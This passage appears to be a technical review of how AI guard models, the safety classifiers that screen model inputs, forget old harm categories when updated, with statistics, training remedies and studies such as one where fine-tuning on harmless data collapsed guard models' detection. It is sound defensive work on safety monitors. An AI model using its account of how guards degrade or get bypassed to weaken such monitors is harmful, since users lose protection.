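This result is evidence against judging forgetting by how far representations have moved. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) classifies forgetting as "true" when they move farther than a set limit, but a large shared shift would exceed that limit even though it is reversible.

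Some losses are real. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues found that models trained close to the limit of what they can store have to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), linearly realigning an image model's representations restored most, but not all, of its accuracy on an old task.

Forgetting in guard models built on pretrained language models probably consists more of repairable losses than of erased representations, at least after a short update. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) found negligible representation forgetting in pretrained image models, though the models' output layers still forgot. None of these experiments used a guard model. Even a repairable loss leaves users unprotected until someone notices and repairs it.

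### How many test items a comparison needs

A developer who wants to show that old detection survived needs enough test items in each category. For a recall of p measured on n items, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When a classifier's recall is 90% on 200 harmful items, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point takes about 3,500 items, and published tests are often much smaller. For example, Iris Content Guard caught 83 of 96 harmful requests about sexual content, which gives a margin of about 7 points.

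*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of approximation below a few hundred items. If a model catches 20 out of 20 items, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but a model with a true recall of 86% would also catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends testing both models on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise because only the items on which they disagree affect the result. Suppose the old model catches 180 of 200 self-harm items, and the new one misses 8 of those but catches 4 that the old one missed. Measured recall falls by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

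This drop is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that detection was preserved. To show that, the developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and then check that the data rule out anything larger. If the models disagree on 6% of items, equally in both directions, an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss requires about 930 items, and the same chance of ruling out a 1-point loss requires about 3,700.

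Those figures are for one category. If each of 14 categories has an 80% chance of passing, and the results are independent, a harmless update will pass all 14 tests only about 4% of the time. A developer who wants to protect every category must either collect far more items or accept a wider margin for some categories.

Near-duplicates make a test set look larger than it is, because ten rewordings of one request provide much less information than ten separate requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with its rewordings. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. It cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, a reported margin of 2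 points should be 4.

### Training under retention constraints

A developer can also build the requirement into training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method stores some examples of each old task and adjusts any training step that would increase the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on one of them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, turned the idea into a formal requirement. An update has "model developmental safety" if, for every protected task k,

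expected loss of the new model on k ≤ expected loss of the old model on k

No gain on one task can make up for a loss on another. In practice, training minimises the loss on the new task plus a penalty for each protected task that has become worse on stored examples:

new-task loss + (1/m) × Σₖ (β/2) × max(0, hₖ)²

Here m is the number of protected tasks, hₖ is the increase in loss on task k, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Tasks whose loss has not increased add nothing to the sum, so the tasks with the largest increases dominate it. Training therefore concentrates on whichever tasks are currently being forgotten most, which a fixed weight for old data does not do.

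Li and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using driving photographs labelled by weather. They tried to improve one weather class while protecting others, and ran each experiment five times. The table shows how many runs left every protected class at least as accurate as before.

| Stored examples per protected class | Foggy: runs with no loss | Foggy: accuracy | Overcast: runs with no loss | Overcast: accuracy |
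|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | – | 39.5% | – | 73.6% |
| 100 | 0 of 5 | 57.2% | 0 of 5 | 87.9% |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 | 49.3% | 1 of 5 | 78.3% |
| 2,000 | 5 of 5 | 43.3% | 3 of 5 | 75.6% |
| 4,000 | 5 of 5 | 42.8% | 5 of 5 | 75.3% |

More stored examples gave better protection, but the model learned less about the new class. Most of the competing methods, including Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's, damaged at least one protected class in almost every setting.

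The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a statistical bound. If the new model meets the constraints on the stored examples, then with probability 1 − δ its expected loss on each protected task rises by no more than

4C/n^α + 2 × √(ln(2m/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of stored examples for that task, and C and α describe how flexible the model is. With 14 protected categories, 4,000 examples each and δ = 0.05, the second term alone allows an increase of 0.056. If the loss is the error rate, that is 5.6 percentage points. Reducing this term to 1 point would take about 127,000 examples per category. The bound is a worst case, and the protected classes did much better than that in the experiments.

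The bound also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the stored examples, and attackers can violate this assumption by changing their wording. It does not ensure that training will find a model that meets the constraints. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to such a model on average, but only if training never stalls at a point where a constraint is still violated.

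The experiments constrain cross-entropy, a smooth loss that depends on the model's probabilities, so recall at a particular threshold can still fall while the loss stays level. A guard model would also need "safe" as a protected class, because a model that flagged everything would have perfect recall in every harm category. Reviewers would first have to check the stored safe examples against the new taxonomy.

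## Updating the same weights

The most direct way to add a harm category is to keep training the existing guard model on examples of the new harm. Because the model uses the same weights to detect every category, this can make it worse at detecting the old ones, even when all the new labels are correct.

### Why new data damages old categories

Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples, which is the opposite of the gradient. If g_new is the gradient on the new examples and g_old is the gradient on an old example, a small step changes the loss on the old example by about

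−η × (g_old · g_new)

where η is the learning rate. The product is positive when both sets of examples call for similar changes to the weights, and the old example then benefits. When the product is negative, the loss on the old example rises. If the batch also contained old examples, their gradients would push back, but in a batch of new examples nothing does.

Suppose a developer adds a category for dangerous medical advice, and the safe examples in the new data include many sad messages from patients. The model can reduce its error by giving less weight to signs of despair, which it also uses to recognise self-harm. The training batch contains no self-harm examples, so training does not penalise that change.

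The output layer also develops a bias towards recently trained classes. In a classifier that picks one category, the gradient for the weights of category k is

(pₖ − yₖ) × h

where pₖ is the predicted probability, yₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and h is the internal representation of the text. During the update, y is 0 for every old category on every example. Each step therefore lowers the old categories' scores on text like the new data, and no step raises them.

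A model that only answers "safe" or "unsafe" can pick up a similar bias from the mix of examples in the update. If half of the old training data was harmful and 90% of the update is, a model that fully adapts to the new mix multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by nine. A harmless text with a score of 0.2 would rise to 0.69 and be blocked at a threshold of 0.5. If only 10% of the update is harmful, a harmful text with a score of 0.8 would fall to 0.31 and be allowed. A new threshold can correct these errors if all scores shift together.

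### Five remedies and what they need from the past

| Method | What the developer must have kept | What protects the old categories |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All the labelled data | Old examples in every stage of training |
| Rehearsal | A sample of the labelled data | Repeated training on the sample |
| Distillation | The old model | Copying the old model's scores |
| Weight penalty | The old weights and a measure of each one's importance | A cost for changing important weights |
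| Adapter | The old weights | Main weights that stay fixed |

Full retraining starts from the base model and trains on old and new data together, so no category is learned after the others. It also gives full weight to wrong old labels, including all 500 among the 50,000 records labeled "safe" in the earlier example.

Rehearsal uses only a sample of the old data. The best-known version is iCaRL, which Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2017 for image recognition. It divides a fixed memory equally among the classes, so each class gets fewer stored examples as the number of classes grows. It picks examples whose average representation is close to the average of their whole class. During an update, the model trains on the new data and the stored examples while also learning to reproduce the old model's scores for the old classes. iCaRL assigns an image to the class whose stored examples have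 the average representation closest to the image's own, which avoids the biased output weights.

That last step would probably work better for harm categories than for "safe". Fraud messages have something in common, so their average is a useful reference point. But harmless messages range from recipes to tax questions, so a guard model would need many reference points for "safe", or an ordinary output layer.

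A small memory makes wrong labels easier to fix. If 500 of the 50,000 records labeled safe are violations of the new category, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 of them, and reviewers could recheck the whole sample. Without that check, if the developer repeats each stored record 25 times to make up for the small sample, the 20 wrong labels count as much in training as the original 500.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses how much old data is enough to prevent forgetting, using a simplified setting with one old and one new behaviour. Supervised training on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour. If a fraction λ of the training samples is old, the best-fitting model produces the old behaviour in a fraction λ of its outputs. A guard model should retain old categories better than this, because the text it reads usually indicates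 which category is relevant.

Distillation needs no old data. Learning without Forgetting, which Li and Hoiem introduced for image networks, runs the new examples through the old model and records its scores for the old classes. The new model then trains on both the new labels and these recorded scores. This protects an old category only as far as the scores show how the old model classifies that category, and scores on a batch of fraud messages will show little about how the model classifies self-harm.

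The recorded scores also preserve the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old model gave a text containing a new kind of harm a 0.05 probability of being unsafe, but its new label is 1, meaning unsafe. If the two targets count equally, the error is lowest at their average, 0.525. The updated model would barely flag the text at a threshold of 0.5 and would miss it at 0.8. A model with a separate output for each category can avoid this by copying only the old categories' scores and letting the new output learn from the new labels.

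Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, protects the weights directly. It minimises

new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the old model's predictions are to that weight. In practice, it is the average squared gradient of the log-probability over old examples. A weight with F = 10 that moves by 0.1 costs as much as a weight with F = 0.1 that moves by 1.

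EWC needs the old data only once, to calculate F. The developer can then delete the data but must keep two numbers for every weight. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these take about 32 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The formula treats each weight's effect as independent of the others, and it is accurate only for small changes to the weights. If the old data labelled a new harm "safe", the weights that produce that label may count as important, and EWC will then penalize changes to them. EWC stores no examples that a reviewer could relabel.

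Adapters leave the main weights unchanged. LoRA, the common kind, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A, which are much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter adds 65,536 weights to the existing 16.8 million. Developers can remove the adapter to get the old model back exactly, so a bad update is easy to reverse. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses LoRA to update a guard model on unfamiliar attacks.

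But while the adapter is switched on, it changes the output for every text, including texts about old harms. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with standard LoRA training in language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It then tested mixing in an approximate substitute for the old training data and penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the original's. Together these changes reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task as well as before. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting, but the models learned the new task slightly less well.

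An adapter does not protect against wrong "safe" labels either. The frozen weights still favour the old verdict, so the adapter has to learn to override it, and any mislabelled records in its training data reinforce that verdict instead.

### The guard model that stopped refusing

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report that a guard model failed completely after training on harmless data. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The models were IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and WildGuard, an open classifier built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for three passes through the data.

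They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify each answer as a refusal, compliance (harmful help) or "ambiguous" (neither).

| Model and measure | Original | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian: refusals | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| Granite Guardian: ambiguous | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3: refusals | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3: ambiguous | 90% | 75% | 65% |
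| WildGuard: refusals | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| WildGuard: ambiguous | 65% | 90% | 80% |

The last column is for training with a penalty that Hossain and colleagues designed to preserve the separation between harmful and harmless text. They ran 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some of them duplicates, through the original model and recorded its activations (internal values) at several layers. From these they calculated 32 directions per layer, giving extra weight to the one that separates the average harmful prompt from the average harmless one. During fine-tuning they added

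λ × average over the prompts of Σ_layers ‖F ⊙ U(h_new − h_old)‖²

Here h_old and h_new are a prompt's activations in the original and current models, U picks out the 32 directions, and F weights each one. The strength λ rises when the gradients of the penalty and the new task conflict and falls when they agree. The method needs the old model and 80 prompts, so it is a form of distillation that copies internal activations instead of scores. If one of the "harmless" prompts violated a new category, the penalty would hold its activations at their old values.

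Hossain and colleagues call F a Fisher weight, but they calculate it from the squared size of the activations. Unlike the F in EWC, it uses no gradients, so it measures which directions are most active and gives little indication of which ones most affect the verdict. They did not report a comparison with equal weights.

Sampling error cannot explain Granite Guardian's drop from 17 refusals out of 20 to none. A model that still refused even 20% of such prompts would refuse none of the 20 only about 1% of the time. The other differences are less certain. Llama Guard went from one refusal to three and then five, and WildGuard from seven to one and then four.

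A bigger problem is that guard models are built to output labels, so refusals are a poor measure of whether they work. Llama Guard's usual answer to a harmful prompt contains no refusal phrase, which would explain why the original version "refused" only one of 20 prompts and gave ambiguous answers to 18. By this measure, Llama Guard improved after the Alpaca training. Hossain and colleagues do not list their keywords, so it is unclear which kinds of answer counted toward Granite Guardian's 85%.

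The internal measurements for Granite Guardian are also odd. After fine-tuning, the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations fell from 12.19 to 0.00. The similarity to the original model's representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was also 0.00, compared with 0.83 for both Llama Guard and WildGuard. Hossain and colleagues interpret the zeros as a complete collapse of the boundary between harmful and harmless text. But the formulas would give much the same values if every activation were zero, which a numerical fault could cause. Repeating the run with another random seed would be an easy way to check.

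A separate test of WildGuard used four public sets of harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether each attack had succeeded. The success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the Alpaca training, but was only 3.6% with the penalty. The percentages fit 36, 67 and 14 successes out of 392 prompts, so this is firmer evidence of damage than the 20-prompt test. However, the test seems to treat WildGuard as a chatbot that might write something harmful, whereas a guard model fails in practice by giving the wrong label.

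The training data also limits what the study can show about new harm categories. Alpaca contains no safety labels and trains a model to answer instructions. A guard model that starts answering them has lost its output format, but it may still be able to recognise harm. A developer adding a category would train on labelled examples in the usual format. The study is good evidence that a guard model can break when fine-tuned on ordinary chat data, which a company might do to adapt it to a specialised field. Testing the effect of a new category would require fine-tuning the same models on labelled examples of one new harm and comparing recall on the old ones.

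### Learning hateful and toxic text in stages

Two studies of smaller classifiers come closer to that experiment. Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, trained BERT-base, an older language model with 110 million parameters, on hate speech in five stages, each covering hate against a different group. With the Civil Comments dataset, the order was religion, gender, race and ethnicity, sexuality, and disability, with 2,557 to 4,000 training examples per stage. The model had to identify both the group and whether the comment was hateful.

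Some versions could store 500 examples in total, split equally among the stages so far. One version also made reworded copies of the stored examples by replacing words with related ones from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary. The table gives average accuracy across all five groups after the final stage.

| Training method | Civil Comments | HateXplain | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments |
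|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 12.9% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| 500 stored examples, chosen at random | 64.2% | 15.5% | 25.7% |
| 500 stored examples with random rewording | 75.9% | 46.2% | 43.3% |

The lowest scores show how strong the bias towards recent classes can be. A model that uses only the last stage's labels can't score above 20%, because earlier groups make up four fifths of the result. HateXplain's last stage has three equally common labels, so a model that always gave one of them would score a third of 20%, or 6.7%, which is the score in the table.

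How the developer chose the stored examples made little difference. Picking them at random, balancing them by label or taking them from clusters all gave scores between 64.2% and 65.1% on Civil Comments. Rewording the examples before each round of training helped much more. Choosing replacement words by meaning raised the score to 76.2%, barely better than choosing them at random.

Rewording stored examples may work partly because it adds more old examples to the training mix, which counteracts the bias. On Civil Comments, it raised accuracy by about 12 points but improved a ranking measure, which is unaffected by shifted scores, by only about two. Senarath and Purohit did not report a comparison with training on several unchanged copies of each stored example, which would show how much the new wording contributes. They also used only one task order for each dataset and gave no result for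 training on all five groups together.

These scores probably overstate how much a guard model's verdicts would suffer, because hate that the classifier assigns to the wrong group counts as an error. But the experiment is easier than a real update in one respect, because each group has its own "not hateful" label, so no old "safe" label becomes wrong when a new group is added.

*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses new ways of disguising the same harm. A BERT-base classifier learned nine kinds of disguise in sequence, such as repeated letters, lookalike characters or an introduction by a supposed expert. Each kind had 2,584 training examples. The labels were always "toxic" and "not toxic", so this is domain-incremental learning. Kang and colleagues tested four task orders.

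| Training method | Average final accuracy | Worst order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine kinds together | 85.9% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| In sequence, no protection | 78.3% | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 79.3% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Distillation (Learning without Forgetting) | 72.3% | 65.4% | 76.6% |
| Gradient Episodic Memory | 81.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% | 85.7% | 87.6% |

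Unprotected training caused far less forgetting here than in the hate-speech experiment, at least partly because the classifier didn't have to learn new labels. Distillation did worse than no protection, probably because it trained the classifier to copy the old model's scores on unfamiliar disguises, which were often no better than guesses. Kang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one kind of disguise performed close to chance on many of the others. A guard model that labels a new harm "safe" with high confidence would be an even worse teacher.

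ContiGuard scored 86.5%, higher than a classifier trained on everything together, but only ContiGuard had GPT-4o mini, a much larger language model, explain what each disguised text might mean. Without those explanations, ContiGuard scored 82.0%, about four points below the jointly trained classifier. Removing the stored examples had a smaller effect, lowering the full system's score to 84.7%. Accuracy also declined more slowly over the sequence with a larger memory.

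The order of updates changed the unprotected classifier's final accuracy by more than six points. A developer can't choose the order in which new harms appear, so a test with one order is weak evidence of how the next update will go. Storing examples helped in both studies, but joint training was still better than any method in the table that used the same information.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

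All the updates described so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised training damaged them.

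They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, which they measure with KL divergence:

Σ_y π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and updated models give to answer y. In a small experiment with images, this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for the Fisher-weighted change in the weights. That is a point against penalties like EWC. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

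Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it can only reward answers that the model already produces. In the image experiment, the model had to show whether a digit was even or odd by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even one. Reinforcement learning kept whichever correct answers the model already favoured, but supervised training forced the model to use particular ones. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training with the correct answers closest to the original model's, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

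In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They included two safety datasets in their tests for forgetting, but averaged those results with results for other abilities. Models forgot much less during supervised training if they generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but generating answers only once, before training, was not enough.

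Other results qualify this finding. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tested a Qwen model of the same size on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning can forget even when its training questions stay the same, because the answers it learns from keep changing. To isolate this effect, they used supervised training on successful answers from reinforcement learning runs, either in their original order or shuffled. In one coding experiment, the model ended 12.4 points below its best earlier results with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order. Replaying earlier successes reduced the performance loss in all six settings, so rehearsal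 remains useful.

The advantage probably shrinks for a guard model that outputs only a label. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express each correct answer in several ways, such as "4" or "four". In this setting, supervised training causes more forgetting because the classifier also learns the teacher's preferred wording. When the teacher has no preferred wording, the gap disappears with unlimited data. A guard model's "unsafe" label has only one wording, so there is no preference to learn. If the old model gives "unsafe" a 5% probability on a new harm and the update must raise that to 95%, the KL divergence on that text is about 2.65 whichever method is used.

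Reinforcement learning could also be slow to learn a harm that the old model confidently labels safe. Suppose the model answers "unsafe" 1% of the time on texts containing that harm, and training samples eight answers per text. For about 92% of these texts, all eight answers will be "safe". Shen and colleagues' method learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so it would learn nothing from those texts. Supervised training learns from the label on every text. Wrong old labels would cause errors with both methods, since a reward based on them would favour the wrong verdict.

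Guard models that explain their reasoning before the verdict have more to gain from reinforcement learning, because many explanations can support the same label. *YuFeng-XGuard* added reinforcement learning after supervised training. The score on multilingual prompts rose from 74.2 to 79.3 when the model explained first, but there was no decisive gain when it gave the label first. Both stages used the same data, and the paper did not measure forgetting on older categories.

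### The case for retraining on everything

If joint training is so hard to beat, a developer could avoid most of these methods by retraining from the base model whenever the taxonomy changes. Senarath and Purohit say full retraining takes a lot of computation, but that seems doubtful at the size of most guard models. Qwen3Guard's dataset is large for a guard model, with 1.19 million examples. At 500 tokens each, one pass through them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 20 hours on one data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The first Llama Guard's 13,997 prompts would take minutes.

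Their other concern, privacy, is more serious, because retraining assumes that the developer still has the data. Meta could reuse its own examples for Llama Guard 3. A company that downloads an open-weight guard model often gets the weights without the training set, so retraining on everything would mean building a new guard model. The company can instead assemble a substitute from public datasets and have the old model label it. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* did much the same without the exact original data. The substitute will preserve the model's ability to detect only the harms it contains, and the old model's labels will include its mistakes.

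The law may prevent even the original developer from keeping examples of some of the worst harms. Most countries restrict the possession of sexual images of children, and privacy law can require a company to erase personal messages. Rehearsal also requires storing old examples, though fewer of them. Distillation and weight penalties avoid storing the material, but they performed poorly in the toxicity experiments. A developer who can't keep the examples could store written descriptions or synthetic text where the law allows it, and would need to test that category with particular care.

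The old "safe" labels may also be out of date, in which case having the data is not enough. Full retraining has an advantage here because reviewers can correct the stored records, whereas the old model's weights contain the same outdated judgements in a form nobody can relabel.

Finally, a retrained model needs new tests for every category. Ruling out a 2-point loss took about 930 harmful items per category in the earlier example, so 14 categories would need about 13,000, nearly as many as all the prompts that Meta labelled for the first Llama Guard. Testing could easily cost more than training. This is a better argument for leaving the old weights unchanged than for choosing fine-tuning over full retraining, because a small update to shared weights can also damage any category and needs the same tests.

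Full retraining on corrected labels is the best-supported choice for a developer who has the original data and may lawfully keep it. A company with only the weights should probably fine-tune on the new category together with a checked sample of substitute data for every old one. It can also train the model to match the old model's scores on the old categories, but should not train it to match the old model's "safe" verdicts on the new harm. No published test on a current guard model compares full retraining with this kind of fine-tuning category by category, so both developers still need to measure recall on the old categories before release.

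## A separate detector for each harm

To keep training on a new harm from damaging the detection of old ones, a developer can give each harm its own classifier, called a detector here. The developer trains a new detector for each new harm and freezes the old ones. A frozen detector always gives the same text the same score, so it cannot forget. It also avoids the failure that Hossain and colleagues reported, in which fine-tuning on harmless data broke a guard model.

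Engineers like this design for practical reasons too. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that a robot's safety layer should consist of parts that engineers can test, replace and update without retraining the rest. A company could likewise withdraw a bad fraud detector without changing its self-harm detector.

Separate detectors also limit the damage from outdated labels. A self-harm detector learns from examples labeled "self-harm" and "not self-harm", and those labels stay correct when the developer adds a romance scam category. Old "safe" records need to be checked for romance scams only if they are used to train the new detector. But freezing a detector also preserves its mistakes. If a policy change makes advice on hiding an eating disorder count as self-harm, the developer has to retrain or replace the self-harm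 detector.

The simplest way to combine the detectors is to block a text if any of them flags it. As long as the existing thresholds stay fixed, adding a detector can only add flags, so recall on the old harms cannot fall. The false-positive rate cannot fall either, and it will usually rise.

### One false-positive budget

If n detectors make independent errors and each flags a fraction f of safe texts, together they flag

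1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If their errors are independent, fourteen detectors that each flag 1% of safe texts will together flag 13.1% of them. To keep the total at 5%, the developer has to raise every detector's threshold until each flags only about 0.37% of safe texts (1 − 0.95^(1/14)), which lowers recall.

The table illustrates this drawback with a hypothetical detector. Its scores have a mean of 0 for safe texts and 3 for texts that contain the harm it detects, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The total false-positive rate is always 5%.

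| Number of detectors | False-positive rate allowed for each | Recall of each on its own harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 1.02% | 75.2% |
| 14 | 0.37% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 0.34% | 61.6% |
| 28 | 0.18% | 53.7% |

Adding a fifteenth detector lowers the recall of each of the other 14 by about one point. Their weights stay the same, but users lose some of the old protection, as they would if a model had forgotten. The same arithmetic applies to a single model with many outputs, such as Iris Content Guard, if the software blocks a text whenever any output is high.

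Real detectors share some of their errors. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" might set off the detectors for both violence and cyberattacks. Together, the 14 detectors would flag 1% of safe texts if they all made exactly the same mistakes, and 14% if no two ever made the same mistake. The 13.1% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case. If half of each detector's false positives came from a small set of texts that all 14 wrongly flagged, and the rest were independent, the total would be about 7.3%.

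A developer can keep the combined false positive rate within 5% without knowing how the detectors' errors are correlated. The combined rate can never exceed the sum of the individual rates, so limiting each of the 14 detectors to 5% / 14, or about 0.36%, is always enough. If the errors overlap a lot, that limit is stricter than necessary, and the detectors miss harmful texts they could have caught. A better method is to run all the detectors on one large set of safe texts and adjust the thresholds until the combined rate reaches 5%. The detectors don't need equal limits, and a developer might allow a higher false positive rate for biological weapons than for copyright.

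Correlated errors make it more likely that a text violating several categories gets past every detector. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of the texts that violate both of their categories. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% of these texts, but if they make the same mistakes, both miss 20%. Detectors fine-tuned from the same base model probably share many errors, so together they should raise fewer false alarms than the formula for independent errors predicts but more often miss the same harmful texts.

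### Combining scores with rules

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), an early guard system, replaced "block if any detector flags it" with weighted logical rules that connect the probabilities from existing detectors. Direct rules link a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". Indirect rules link categories to each other, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm".

The system considers every combination of true and false for the categories and the verdict, and gives each combination a score:

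likelihood according to the detectors × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The probability of "unsafe" is the share of the total score that belongs to combinations in which "unsafe" is true. Suppose the self-harm detector gives a text 0.6, a general detector gives "unsafe" 0.4, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe" with a weight of 5. Only the combination of self-harm and a safe verdict breaks the rule. The violation divides that combination's score by about 148, so it adds almost nothing to the total, and the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.62.

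Kang and Li compared the rules with taking the highest score from the same detectors. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Averaged over six datasets, the area was 0.869 with the rules and 0.816 with the highest score.

To add a harm, a developer adds a detector and writes rules that connect it to the existing categories. Learning the rules' weights doesn't require labelled text, because simulated scores worked about as well as real data. Kang and Li acknowledge that having to write the rules is a limitation. The number of combinations also doubles with every category, reaching 32,768 for 14 categories and a verdict. Putting related categories in separate groups avoids most of these combinations. Two groups of seven, each with the verdict, need only 512. In Kang and Li's tests, grouping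 cut the reasoning time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text with the same average performance.

They tested expansion by adding detectors for hate, sexual content, harassment and violence in turn. After each addition, they scored the system on samples from all four categories, which gives a four-by-four grid. They report high scores in the half of the grid that covers categories already added. The system kept detecting old harms after each addition, as one would expect when nobody retrains the old detectors. Their conclusion does not extend to the other half of the grid, so the result is no evidence that the system catches harms before it has a detector for them.

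A measure that covers all thresholds also cannot show whether more safe text gets blocked at a fixed threshold, and the formula suggests that more would be. With direct rules alone and a large weight, a detector that gives a text probability p multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 1 / (1 − p), which is never below 1. If the general detector gives a harmless text 0.4 and each of 14 category detectors gives it 0.05, rules with a weight of 5 raise the result to 0.58, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the text.

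### Why identifying the right detector is hard

A guard system that reports a category must also work out which detector to believe. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, analysed this problem for class-incremental learning in general. A task, in their terms, is a group of classes learned together, which here means the categories that one detector covers. The probability of the correct class is a product:

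P(class) = P(class, given its task) × P(task)

If a detector assigns the correct category a probability of 0.9 among its own categories, but the system assigns that detector's task a probability of only 0.5, the correct category's final probability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The usual logarithmic loss turns this product into a sum, so the total loss is at most the loss within the task plus the loss in identifying the task. Freezing a detector only keeps the loss within its task from increasing.

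Working out which task an input belongs to can add a lot of error. Kim and colleagues tested HAT, a method that almost eliminates forgetting by reserving important weights for each task, on 100 classes of small photographs learned in ten tasks. Accuracy was 84.0% when the system was given the task each image came from, and 41.1% when it had to infer the task.

They also proved that identifying the task depends on out-of-distribution detection, which in this case means each detector's ability to recognise inputs from outside its own task. Suppose there are T tasks and each detector answers "is this mine?" with a loss of at most δ. If the system divides each detector's "yes" probability by the sum of all of them, the loss in identifying the task is at most

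T × (e^δ − 1)

For 14 detectors that each give the right answer a probability of 99%, this comes to 0.141, so the correct task gets a probability of at least 86.8%. The shortfall of at most 13.2% almost equals the combined false-positive rate of 14 detectors at 1% each, because every extra detector adds a chance of a wrong "yes".

Conversely, Kim and colleagues showed that any classifier with a low class-incremental loss, however it was trained, must at least implicitly contain a good out-of-distribution detector for each task. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that class-incremental learning is possible, but has to assume that out-of-distribution detection is learnable.

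Better detection helped in practice. When Kim and colleagues trained each HAT task with CSI, a stronger out-of-distribution method, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 63.3%. The smaller part of this gain came from better classification within each task, as accuracy with the task known rose from 84.0% to 92.0%. The larger part came from picking the right task more often. Among images the system could classify correctly when the task was known, the share for which it also picked the right task rose from about 49% to 69%.

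Separately trained detectors can also use different scales, so a score of 0.8 for fraud may mean something different from 0.8 for self-harm. Kim and colleagues corrected this by using a memory of 2,000 stored examples to fit a multiplier and an offset for each task, which raised accuracy to 65.2% in this experiment. Keeping some old data therefore helps even when the system's parts are frozen.

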